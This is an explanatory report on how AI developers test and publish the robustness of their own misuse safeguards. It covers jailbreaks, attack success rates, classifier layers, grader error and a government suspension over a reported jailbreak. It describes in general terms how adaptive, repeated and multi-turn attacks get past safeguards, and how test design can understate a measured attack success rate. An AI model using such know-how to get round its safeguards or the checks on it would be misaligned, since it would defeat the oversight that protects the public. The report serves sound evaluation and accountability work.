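# Developer conflicts of interest in self-reported AI safeguard evaluations

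## How AI developers test and report their own safeguards

Companies that build large AI models usually run their own tests of how well those models resist misuse, and then publish the results. They also sell access to the models, and a good result makes a model easier to release and sell. The people who design, run and write up the tests therefore have a conflict of interest, because their employer benefits from a good result. Medical writers have studied this problem seriously since the 1980s, largely because drug companies pay for research on their own products. Finance has a similar problem, because companies pay the auditors who check their accounts. The question is newer in AI, where developers only began to publish policies on severe risks in September 2023.

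### What safeguards protect against

A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from giving harmful help. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the policies of twelve developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The policies focus on a few severe kinds of misuse, most often help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. All twelve developers promise safeguards for released models, and nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger protection. OpenAI's policy prohibits releasing a model that reaches its "High" threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, so safeguard tests help determine whether a product ships.

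Safeguards can determine how widely a developer offers a model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, which is why Anthropic can offer it to everybody. Organisations with a legitimate need for Mythos, which has looser safeguards, have to apply for access.

Developers use layers of safeguards. They train the model itself to decline certain requests, and they surround it with classifiers that sort inputs and outputs into harmful and harmless. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship in July 2026. One set of classifiers monitors the model's internal activations, the numbers that the network computes on its way to an answer. If these suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer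 while a separate check determines whether to block it or let it resume. A fast classifier also picks out conversations about biology or hacking and passes them to a "safety reasoner", a model that OpenAI trained to classify each response against a list of threats and block the high-risk ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a similar two-stage design, in which an older model answers flagged requests on most interfaces.

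The outermost layer of safeguards monitors whole accounts, which can reveal patterns that aren't visible in any single message. When an account's conversations cross a risk threshold, OpenAI may send the account for deeper automated review, and sometimes human review, and may then restrict, suspend or ban it.

Safeguards can also make a model refuse legitimate requests. The first prototype in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) withstood thousands of hours of human attack but refused far too many harmless questions. A later version did about as well on synthetic tests with a 0.38% increase in refusal rates. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledged that when Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, its safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, sometimes by harmless requests. Any developer can make a model very robust by letting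 it refuse nearly everything, so a robustness figure means little without the refusal rate for harmless requests.

### The terms of a safeguard test

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give harmful help despite its safeguards. For example, a specially built prompt might get a model to write malicious code that it refuses to write when asked plainly.

A universal jailbreak works across most harmful requests in a domain, for example a single prompt that unlocks nearly every item on a list of forbidden biology questions. Developers worry about these more than about one-off failures because serious misuse takes many exchanges. In a May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic assumed that a person trying to build a weapon would need dozens of queries over weeks or months. OpenAI similarly argues that a hacker who needs a new jailbreak at every turn faces an exponential increase in effort.

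Testers use different thresholds for calling a jailbreak "universal". OpenAI asked its outside testers, as a first filter, for prohibited output on "multiple examples". Xander Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the work of the UK government's AI Security Institute, used the more practical criterion that a jailbreak must let a user complete a harmful process that takes many interactions. There is also no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, as Anthropic pointed out in 2026 when it proposed one.

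Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts, or of harmful requests under attack, that obtain harmful help. Some developers instead report the share that fail, so a higher number is better. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If every request not refused counts as a successful attack, the ASRs are 8.5% and 41%.

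In red-teaming, people or programs try to defeat a system's safeguards to find weaknesses. Four private organisations red-teamed GPT-5.6 for OpenAI before its launch, with access from 3 June 2026. A grader, which can be a person or a model, decides whether a response counts as harmful help. It might be a second language model that compares each answer with a checklist written by biologists. Developers publish the results in a system card, a report released with the model. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 is about 80 pages long, and Anthropic's for Fable 5.1 is more than 200.

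### From test to published figure in six steps

In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI reports an attack success rate of 0% for the best universal jailbreak that its automated search had found. A figure like this depends on six decisions, and the developer normally makes all of them.

A developer first decides which harmful requests to test. OpenAI used CyberGym, a public benchmark of software vulnerabilities, so outsiders can look up the tasks. Its test of biological refusals is less transparent. OpenAI drew the prompts from synthetic data, red-teaming and real traffic, but reports only category names and scores. It also keeps its newest biological threat scenarios private, saying the details could be dangerous, though it has shown them to selected outsiders. The developer also writes the policy that defines which requests count as harmful. Anthropic, for instance, lets Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities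 in source code but blocks the same search in compiled programs. The choice of requests can greatly affect how strong a safeguard appears. Davies reported that his team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful topics.

The next step is to attack the safeguards. OpenAI's programs used more than 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a specialised AI chip) to search for universal jailbreaks, and OpenAI then measured the best one. A separate evaluation in the same card uses multi-turn attacks from internal red-teaming exercises. OpenAI describes these attacks in general terms and does not publish them. It has a good reason to withhold them, since anybody could use a working attack once it was public, but readers then can't judge whether the attacks were any good. When outside testers take part, the developer gives up the most control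 at this step, because the testers bring their own attacks.

The developer then chooses which version of the model to test and which safeguard layers to switch on. With blocking off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of the CyberGym tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With that stage's safeguards on, the success rate was 10.0%. For the multi-turn evaluation, OpenAI instead tested the bare model without its production classifiers, and says so. Anthropic likewise chooses case by case between testing Mythos 5.1 and the more heavily protected Fable 5.1, and notes which one it used. Of the six decisions, this may be the easiest for outsiders to follow, provided the developer states the configuration.

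Grading is harder to check. On CyberGym the attacker succeeds by solving a task, which requires fairly little judgment, but grading a free-text answer means judging whether it meaningfully helps someone do harm. OpenAI warns that when the attacker has a large budget, both the model and the grader must withstand the attacks, and it expects scores to vary more as a result. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes a partial check, which is to calibrate automatic graders against the scores of human experts. Someone who has only the system card may learn the grading standard but cannot regrade unreleased responses. Comparing cards over time also helps little because, as OpenAI cautions, policies, graders and datasets change from one card to the next.

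After grading, the developer patches the safeguards and retests them. OpenAI measured a 10.0% success rate for one attack, added mitigations, and measured 0% when it ran the same attack again. The second result shows that OpenAI blocked that particular attack, but not whether a new one would succeed. The AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of its own cyber testing of GPT-5.6. The developer also decides how many rounds to run and which round to report. OpenAI published both results, but if it had published only the second, readers would not have known about the first.

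Developers also decide which results to publish, and they do publish some unwelcome ones. OpenAI disclosed a slight decline in GPT-5.6 Sol's biological refusals, from 0.958 to 0.943 on the most severe category, and called its multi-turn jailbreak results "directional rather than definitive". Outside readers can weigh the results in the system card, but they will not know about a test that the developer ran and left out unless somebody else mentions it.

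### What a conflict of interest is

The standard definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine. Thompson (1993), in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, described a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to unduly influence a professional's judgment about a primary interest. A committee of the US Institute of Medicine built on that work in 2009. Its chapter, the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, refers to circumstances that create a *risk* of undue influence. The rewording makes clear that a conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest actually influences anyone, so a person with a conflict may be entirely honest. Bias means that the secondary interest did distort a judgment, which requires separate evidence.

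In medicine, the primary interests include the welfare of patients and the integrity of research. Secondary interests include money, promotion and recognition, most of which are legitimate and even desirable within limits. Policies focus on money because it is easier to measure and regulate than ambition, though the committee did not think it more corrupting. The committee also noted research suggesting that small gifts may influence decisions and that people can be influenced without being aware of it.

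For an AI developer, which has no patients, the natural primary interest is to judge accurately whether its safeguards are good enough. The developer has publicly undertaken to make that judgment before it releases a dangerous model. Revenue, the launch date and the company's reputation are secondary interests.

The committee gave two reasons for rejecting the common defense that others should judge the work and ignore the finances of whoever did it. Most people affected by a decision cannot judge its validity, and those who can may only be able to do so after the damage is done. Many professional decisions are also close, with plausible reasons on several sides, so whether people accept them depends on whether they trust whoever made them. Safeguard testing involves such decisions, since a developer has several defensible options at each of the six steps. An honest employee could choose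 the flattering option every time without writing anything false. Investigating motives would not settle much, because the committee considered them usually impossible to establish reliably, and harder still to establish for institutions than for individuals.

### Why developers test their own models all the same

Taking testing away from developers would remove the conflict of interest, but a good deal would also be lost, because much of the work needs access that few outsiders have. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train and tune its activation classifiers separately for each one. Anthropic improves its cyber classifiers by feeding them attacks from its own automated red-teaming, so testing is part of how it builds them.

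Time also limits outside testing. Faults are far easier to fix before release than after, and a developer can begin testing on snapshots of a model that is still in training. The AI Security Institute names tight pre-release timelines as a key difficulty, and its most thorough tier of testing can take several weeks. Outsiders also need to learn the system. OpenAI prefers red-teamers who have worked on earlier launches, and for GPT-5.6 it let all of them see the safety reasoner's chain of thought and get live feedback from the classifiers, which a developer's own staff can do every day.

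Some evidence suggests that developers' work on safeguards makes models harder to jailbreak. Davies's team jailbroke one model in about ten minutes, using an attack it already knew, but needed more than seven hours for a model released six months later. Davies attributed such gains mainly to targeted investment by the companies, for example in separate classifiers, and much less to models becoming more capable. As of December 2025, his team had still jailbroken every model it had tried.

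These are strong reasons for a developer to look for faults in its own safeguards, but they give less support for letting it choose which result to publish, because that choice requires no special access to the model. Even so, outside testers are not ready to take over completely. The AI Security Institute describes independent evaluations as a complement to internal ones, and it judged that the science was not mature enough for any evaluator to certify a system as safe.

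## What a developer gains and risks by overstating robustness

A developer overstates the robustness of its safeguards when it claims more than its evidence supports. It may do so on purpose, or its staff may make the flattering choice at several of the six steps. Companies have commercial reasons to want a strong result, and some to avoid an exaggerated one.

### What a strong result is worth

Strong safeguards can allow a developer to sell a restricted product to anyone. In April 2026 Anthropic released the first model in its most capable tier, which it calls "Mythos-class", but only to a small group of organisations that defend important software. In June it released Fable 5, a model in the same tier, to the general public at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text). In the launch post, Anthropic presented its red-teaming results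 alongside those prices and testimonials from customers, including some in law and finance.

Cautious customers have little evidence of robustness beyond the developer's own claims. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that users, investors and insurers need reliable ways to verify that promised safeguards exist. A customer who can't check a claim must either trust it or go without the product, so the developer gains more from a confident claim.

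Launch dates also create pressure. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic went from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to launching a public version in less than three months. Anthropic wrote that its priority was to release Fable safely "as soon as we could", even if the safeguards were too broad. Its documented response to the time pressure was therefore to block more requests, not to overstate robustness. But the UK's AI Security Institute had only a brief initial window for testing. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) makes the stronger claim that developers design evaluations to confirm that a model is ready to launch rather than to find as many failures as possible, but it does not measure how often this happens.

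Investors also care whether a model can go on general sale. When Anthropic launched Fable, it had recently raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed to list its shares, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). A 1% change in that valuation would be almost $10 billion. This is a large financial interest, but nobody has documented that it influenced a safeguard test.

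A good result can also get a model past the developer's own release threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's safety policy, has written about the related case of capability tests. He said the policy's original version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. Gallagher quotes him in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks such policies.

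Gallagher also reports that in August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, promised not to deploy any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the limit. This might be a coincidence, but outsiders can't tell whether xAI made the model more honest in general or only tuned it to pass. OpenAI faced a dispute in February 2026 over whether its policy required extra safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. The company called its own wording ambiguous, two outside critics thought it was clear, and no independent body existed to decide.

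Finally, a developer needs governments to allow it to sell its models. The US government effectively closed every market to Fable 5 within four days of its launch. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the US export-control bureau, told a House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026). Developers therefore have a strong reason to persuade officials, as well as customers, that their safeguards work.

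### What holds a developer back

Once a model is public, anybody with an account can attack it. Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak in Fable 5 within days, and CyberScoop reported that another cybersecurity researcher claimed to have found one too. Since outsiders will almost certainly find some jailbreak in any current model, claiming absolute safety is very risky. A developer takes much less risk by saying only that nobody has found a universal jailbreak, because a narrow one wouldn't disprove that.

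Developers can also influence who tests their models, and when. According to Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic let the AI Security Institute test Mythos 5 before its release but not the later Mythos 5.1. The reason is unclear and may have had nothing to do with avoiding bad results. Still, when fewer skilled outsiders test a model before launch, its developer is less likely to face embarrassing results on launch day.

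Confident claims can also reduce trust in a developer. Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reported that, after the government acted against Fable, a senior official complained that Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust. Anthropic's earlier warnings made its position harder. The Decoder's *US government forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* noted the irony that, after months of stressing how dangerous its Mythos-class models were, the company had to argue that models already on sale could do the same things. A developer that advertises both exceptional power and exceptional safeguards should expect more alarm when a safeguard fails.

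Customers also punish developers whose safeguards refuse legitimate requests. Many users complained that Fable's safeguards were too broad, and Anthropic said that keeping customer data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks carried "real costs for us with customers". The risk of losing customers discourages a developer from improving its robustness figure by blocking nearly everything. But it can also make overstatement more tempting, because a developer could win customers back by quietly loosening its safeguards while still describing them as strong.

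### When overstating pays

A simple inequality puts these incentives together. Let G be what a developer gains by overstating, compared with making an accurate claim. Let q be the chance that somebody exposes the overstatement, and L the loss if they do. If the developer keeps G either way, overstating pays on average when

G > q × L.

Suppose an exaggerated claim would earn a developer $30 million in extra profit, and exposure would cost it $200 million in cancelled contracts (both figures are invented). With a 10% chance of exposure, the expected loss is $20 million, so the developer gains $10 million on average by overstating. It would break even at a 15% chance of exposure (30/200).

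A remedy can raise q, raise L or reduce G. If more outside testing raises q to 25%, the expected loss becomes $50 million and overstating no longer pays. Fines that double L to $400 million would also work, since even a 10% chance of exposure would then mean an expected loss of $40 million. If an outside tester chooses the attacks and publishes the results, the developer has much less room to exaggerate, and G shrinks towards zero.

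L should include only the loss that comes from overstating. If an honest developer would have lost $50 million from the same jailbreak, that $50 million doesn't deter exaggeration. L also excludes harm to the public unless courts, regulators or customers make the developer pay for it. Overstating can therefore be profitable for a developer even when it harms the public.

Employees don't need to do this calculation for the incentive to affect them. If q is low, those who make flattering choices will rarely be proved wrong, and they may come to see those choices as normal.

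### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026 and called its safeguards "robust enough for a general release". The company reported that a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find faults, had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. It also reported that its classifiers kept Fable from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks. An outside partner had sent Fable single harmful requests, plain and disguised with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable had complied with none. Anthropic also disclosed that the AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak, and said that probably nobody could prevent such jailbreaks completely.

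That week, Amazon researchers got Fable to provide information that its safeguards were supposed to block. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to Herrera and Nolan. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, but stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all leading models, not just Anthropic's. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

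An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned the company at 1 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department's export-control directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everybody by about 10 p.m. It was the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model.

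The two sides gave different accounts of that day, both reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A source familiar with Anthropic said the company had received no earlier warning of a national security threat.

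They also disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day, Anthropic said that the technique had revealed only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities and that other public models could find them too. The company repeated that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, but did not mention the AI Security Institute's progress towards one, which Anthropic had disclosed three days earlier.

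Katie Moussouris, a security expert, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and largely agreed with the company. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she described the behaviour as ordinary defensive work and argued that blocking it would only make the model worse for defenders. She told *The Atlantic* that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). About 100 cybersecurity professionals signed an open letter calling on the government to lift the controls.

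The government's concern did have some basis, however. Kahn (2026) explained in *Fortune* that attackers could use the same process to find weaknesses in software. According to We Got This Covered, a senior White House official told Politico that the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings. Verifying that a jailbreak works does not show how much it would help an attacker, though.

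Outsiders could not settle that question either, because few had seen the evidence. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report. On 18 June, four House members from both parties wrote to the commerce secretary asking for the technical evaluations behind the directive. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), also asked whether the department had tested all models against the same standard. Kessler told the House committee in July that the government had acted on its own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body.

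Amazon also had conflicting interests. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells access to Claude through its cloud service, so it stood to lose money if the government acted. That makes its report more credible in one respect, but Amazon also develops AI models that compete with Anthropic's. Its reasons for testing Fable are still unclear, although a source told Politico that the government had asked for its feedback.

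Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington and reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* gives the same dates for the end of the controls and the relaunch.

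Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, a detail missing from the company's statement of 12 June. Every other model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. The 99% figure measures resistance to one known technique, much like OpenAI's retest of an attack it had already patched.

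Anthropic also wrote that researchers at CAISI, the body to which Kessler had referred the committee, had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The wording is Anthropic's, and a reader would need CAISI's own account to know what it tested and whether it had any reservations.

### What the suspension penalised

The suspension shows that regulatory losses can be very large and sudden. Because of a single reported jailbreak, Anthropic lost its newest product for more than two weeks while preparing to list its shares.

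Amazon's finding does not show that Anthropic overstated Fable's robustness. Anthropic's main claim was that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, and the finding was narrow, as far as it has been described publicly. It is harder to say whether the safeguards were "robust enough for a general release", because there was no agreed standard for "enough". Later outside tests of Fable 5 bear on that question more directly.

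The episode is also a poor guide to what a typical developer would lose because other disputes were involved. The administration had already labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a disagreement over military uses of its models. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. The title of a Semafor article, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, points to another motive.

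Whether the threat of a loss deters overstatement depends on what triggers the loss. If a government withdraws a model simply because somebody has jailbroken it, honest developers lose as much as those who overstated their model's robustness, so the penalty does little to discourage overstatement. It may even encourage secrecy. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the directive could make AI companies less open with the government.

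A source familiar with the government's thinking suggested a different trigger, telling Axios that Anthropic had been "overly confident" and that the government would not have acted if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated. If so, the government was punishing Anthropic's response to the report, which would give other developers a reason to take outside findings seriously. Those developers can't be sure, however, because Anthropic says the directive gave no specific details of the government's concern.

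### Who decides how serious a jailbreak is

Much of the dispute came down to severity. When Fable returned, Anthropic said that it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a shared framework for measuring it. The draft scores each jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models.
- Breadth, or how many different offensive tasks the same technique works for.
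- Ease of weaponisation, or how little human effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- Discoverability, or how easily somebody else could obtain the technique.

If Anthropic's comparisons are right, Amazon's finding would score very low on capability gain, since weaker models could do the same things. It might score high on discoverability, because the press soon described the technique. The June draft did not explain how to combine the four scores, so two people could agree on every score and still disagree about overall severity.

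The first criterion also depends on what other models can do. As they improve, the same jailbreak will score lower, even if it would help an attacker as much as before. This makes sense for deciding which problem to fix first, because blocking something freely available elsewhere achieves little. The score is less reassuring as a measure of total risk, since every developer could justify a low score by citing other developers' models.

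Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers who grade jailbreaks of their own models have an incentive to understate the severity, because they like to boast that their models withstand outside attack and a confirmed universal jailbreak hurts their reputation. Developers often grade by unpublished rules, and a finding that one treats as very serious might barely interest another. Some may prefer not to acknowledge a report at all, partly for fear of liability. Barton-Cooper sent xAI evidence of a universal jailbreak in October 2025, including redacted instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

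Much of this evidence is personal experience, and Gleave also has an interest as head of FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers. But the objection identifies a weakness in the draft framework. Anthropic promises to start deploying mitigations for the most severe class of jailbreaks immediately once it has confirmed the severity. If Anthropic does the confirming, it also decides when its promise applies.

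Developers need to make the first judgment themselves because they can't wait for an outside panel during a live attack, but an independent expert could review the grade afterwards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that developers publish their grading rules and let researchers appeal to such an expert. If a developer overruled the expert, its leadership would have to approve the decision and include it in published statistics. In the longer run, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want reports graded by an independent clearing house modelled on one that has coordinated fixes for software vulnerabilities since 1988.

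Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the severity framework that Anthropic and its partners had published by August. They also praise Anthropic's new channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks in Fable, which is open to anyone and lets researchers publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with the company. Anthropic's programme for jailbreaks involving biological and chemical weapons remained far more restrictive. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure after the suspension, not to the severity of the risks.

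## How test design can lower the reported attack success rate

The tester decides what counts toward an attack success rate, although the rate looks more objective than a severity grade because it is a simple count. The same safeguards can produce a rate close to zero or above 50%, depending on which attacks the tester tries, how often each is tried, and who judges the answers. Most of these choices have a legitimate reason.

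Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken an ASR to the survival rate in a clinical trial. The survival rate describes the patients in the trial, but doctors want to know how future patients will do. Similarly, an ASR describes one set of attacks on one system, but readers want to know how the safeguards will hold up against future attackers. A figure can mislead because it measures something other than what readers want to know, as when somebody compares two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another. It can also measure the right thing inaccurately, for example because the grader makes mistakes.

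### Easy, outdated and fixed attacks

The cheapest test uses a fixed set of attacks, often jailbreaks that are already public. This tends to lower the ASR, because developers have usually had time to train their models against well-known jailbreaks. But a developer can repeat the same test on every new model to check whether anything has got worse.

Results in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) suggest how weak such attacks can be. Adding a jailbreak lowered the share of harmful requests that the model answered, from 7% to 2% for the thinking version and from 5% to zero for the non-thinking version. The model had probably learned to recognise the jailbreaks as hostile, which is useful, but the 2% figure would then be very weak evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar attack. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes another in-house set, made up of single-message attacks, although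 real attackers can continue the conversation.

An adaptive attack changes in response to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The originally reported ASRs were near zero for most of the 12. OpenAI's multi-turn test of GPT-5.6 is also adaptive to some degree, since its attack strategies can probe the model and change course during a conversation.

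Adaptive testing is slow and expensive, and its results depend on the attackers' skill, which makes models harder to compare. A developer can reasonably use both kinds of test. But a low attack success rate from an adaptive test is only impressive if the attackers were skilled and had plenty of time, so readers need to know how much effort went into the test.

### The number of attempts

Suppose an attack works with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent of each other. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability

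1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A developer could truthfully report an attack success rate of 1% (the share of attempts that succeed) or 63% (the share of requests that the attacker gets answered within 100 attempts).

| Success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
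|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

Researchers sometimes compare one attack's success rate over many attempts with another's success rate on a single attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% and another 31%. The first score allowed 392 attempts per request, while the second allowed one.

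Repeating a request can greatly raise the attack success rate, even without a jailbreak. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model from Meta. The model answered none of them when asked once. When the researchers collected 100 responses to each request, the grader that gave the lowest figure found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests, and a rough manual check found one for 42%.

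A developer may still have good reasons to report the success rate for single attempts. This rate estimates how often any one attempt gets past the model's safeguards, and a developer that monitors use may ban an account long before its hundredth attempt.

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula is only a rough guide. One reason is that some requests are harder to get answered than others. Suppose half of the requests have a 2% chance per attempt and the model never answers the other half. The average is still 1% per attempt, but after 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded on 0.5 × (1 − 0.98^100), or about 43%, of requests instead of the 63% the formula predicts, and can never exceed 50%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) discusses earlier studies in which success grew with the number of attempts along a power law, much more slowly than the formula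 predicts. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the curve is a clean power law, but also traces its shape to differences between prompts.

Attackers also learn from their failures, which raises p. Developers may notice the repeated attempts and block the attack, which lowers p. Extrapolating from a single-attempt rate can therefore give too high or too low a figure, so measuring success at several numbers of attempts is safer. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) recommend choosing those numbers before the test.

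### The mix of harmful requests

An overall ASR is an average, so it depends on the share of each kind of request in the test. Suppose a model's safeguards fail on 1% of biology requests and 20% of fraud requests (both figures are invented). The overall ASR is 2.9% if biology makes up nine-tenths of the test, and 10.5% if the two are split evenly. Real differences between topics can also be large. Davies's team needed hours to bypass safeguards against biological misuse and minutes for other harms. A developer can reasonably concentrate on biological weapons, because the harm could be far worse, but readers then need separate results for each category.

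Public benchmarks also differ in difficulty. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, ran the same nine families of attack on requests from two benchmarks, using one small open model and one grader. The model failed to refuse 58.1% of the time on one benchmark and 42.8% on the other, a gap of 15.3 percentage points. After adjusting for topic, the remaining gap of 11.4 points could have been due to chance.

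Some prompts in these tests aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier study and found questions such as how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. They thought answers to only one of ten prompts about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's policy. Models rightly answer such prompts, which inflates the ASR, so a developer has good reason to remove them. But the developer also decides which borderline prompts to remove, and it could lower its ASR by removing the ones its model tends to answer.

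Figures from the same developer can differ a great deal depending on the test. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model complied with 1.1% of a broad set of requests that it should have refused, and with 7.8% of an in-house set of hacking requests, which included borderline requests and some with both harmful and legitimate uses.

### The layers switched on

Switching on classifiers and filters lowers the attack success rate. Testing the complete system is fair because that is what customers use, but testing the model alone is also useful. OpenAI runs its standard tests of disallowed content without the classifiers and filters, to check that the model itself behaves acceptably.

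Readers may wrongly apply a figure for one configuration to another. xAI states that it tested Grok 4.5 on chemical and biological weapons requests with all safeguards enabled. For its jailbreak test, it mentions only "the refusal safeguards", and elsewhere it notes that the model "may be augmented" with filters. Readers can't tell whether those filters were on when xAI measured its jailbreak figure.

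Multiplying the failure rates of separate layers can also understate the overall ASR. OpenAI reported that its monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 80.6% of high-risk cases in a deliberately difficult set of cybersecurity conversations and missed 19.4%. If a jailbreak got harmful help from the bare model half the time, multiplying the two rates would give an overall ASR of 9.7%. That figure is right only if the layers fail independently, and a skilled attacker will look for a jailbreak that defeats both. For biology, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers to make their failures less correlated.

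### The grader

A grader can wrongly count a harmless answer as harmful (a false positive), which raises the ASR, or miss a harmful answer (a false negative), which lowers it. Chouldechova and colleagues express this as a formula. Let a be the true ASR, t the share of harmful answers that the grader catches, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. On average, the reported ASR is

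t × a + f × (1 − a).

In one of their examples, two models both have a true ASR of 50%, and the grader correctly judges 80% of each model's answers. But the reported ASR is 46% for one model and 60% for the other, because the grader makes different kinds of mistakes on their answers.

When safeguards are strong, most reported successes can be false positives. Suppose the true ASR is 1%, and a grader catches 90% of harmful answers but wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The reported ASR will be about 5.9%, and most of the successes counted will be errors. Repeated attempts make this worse. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers has about a 63% chance of flagging at least one out of 100, if its errors are independent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) corrected ASRs for such errors and found a case in which the attack that had looked strongest ranked weakest after the correction.

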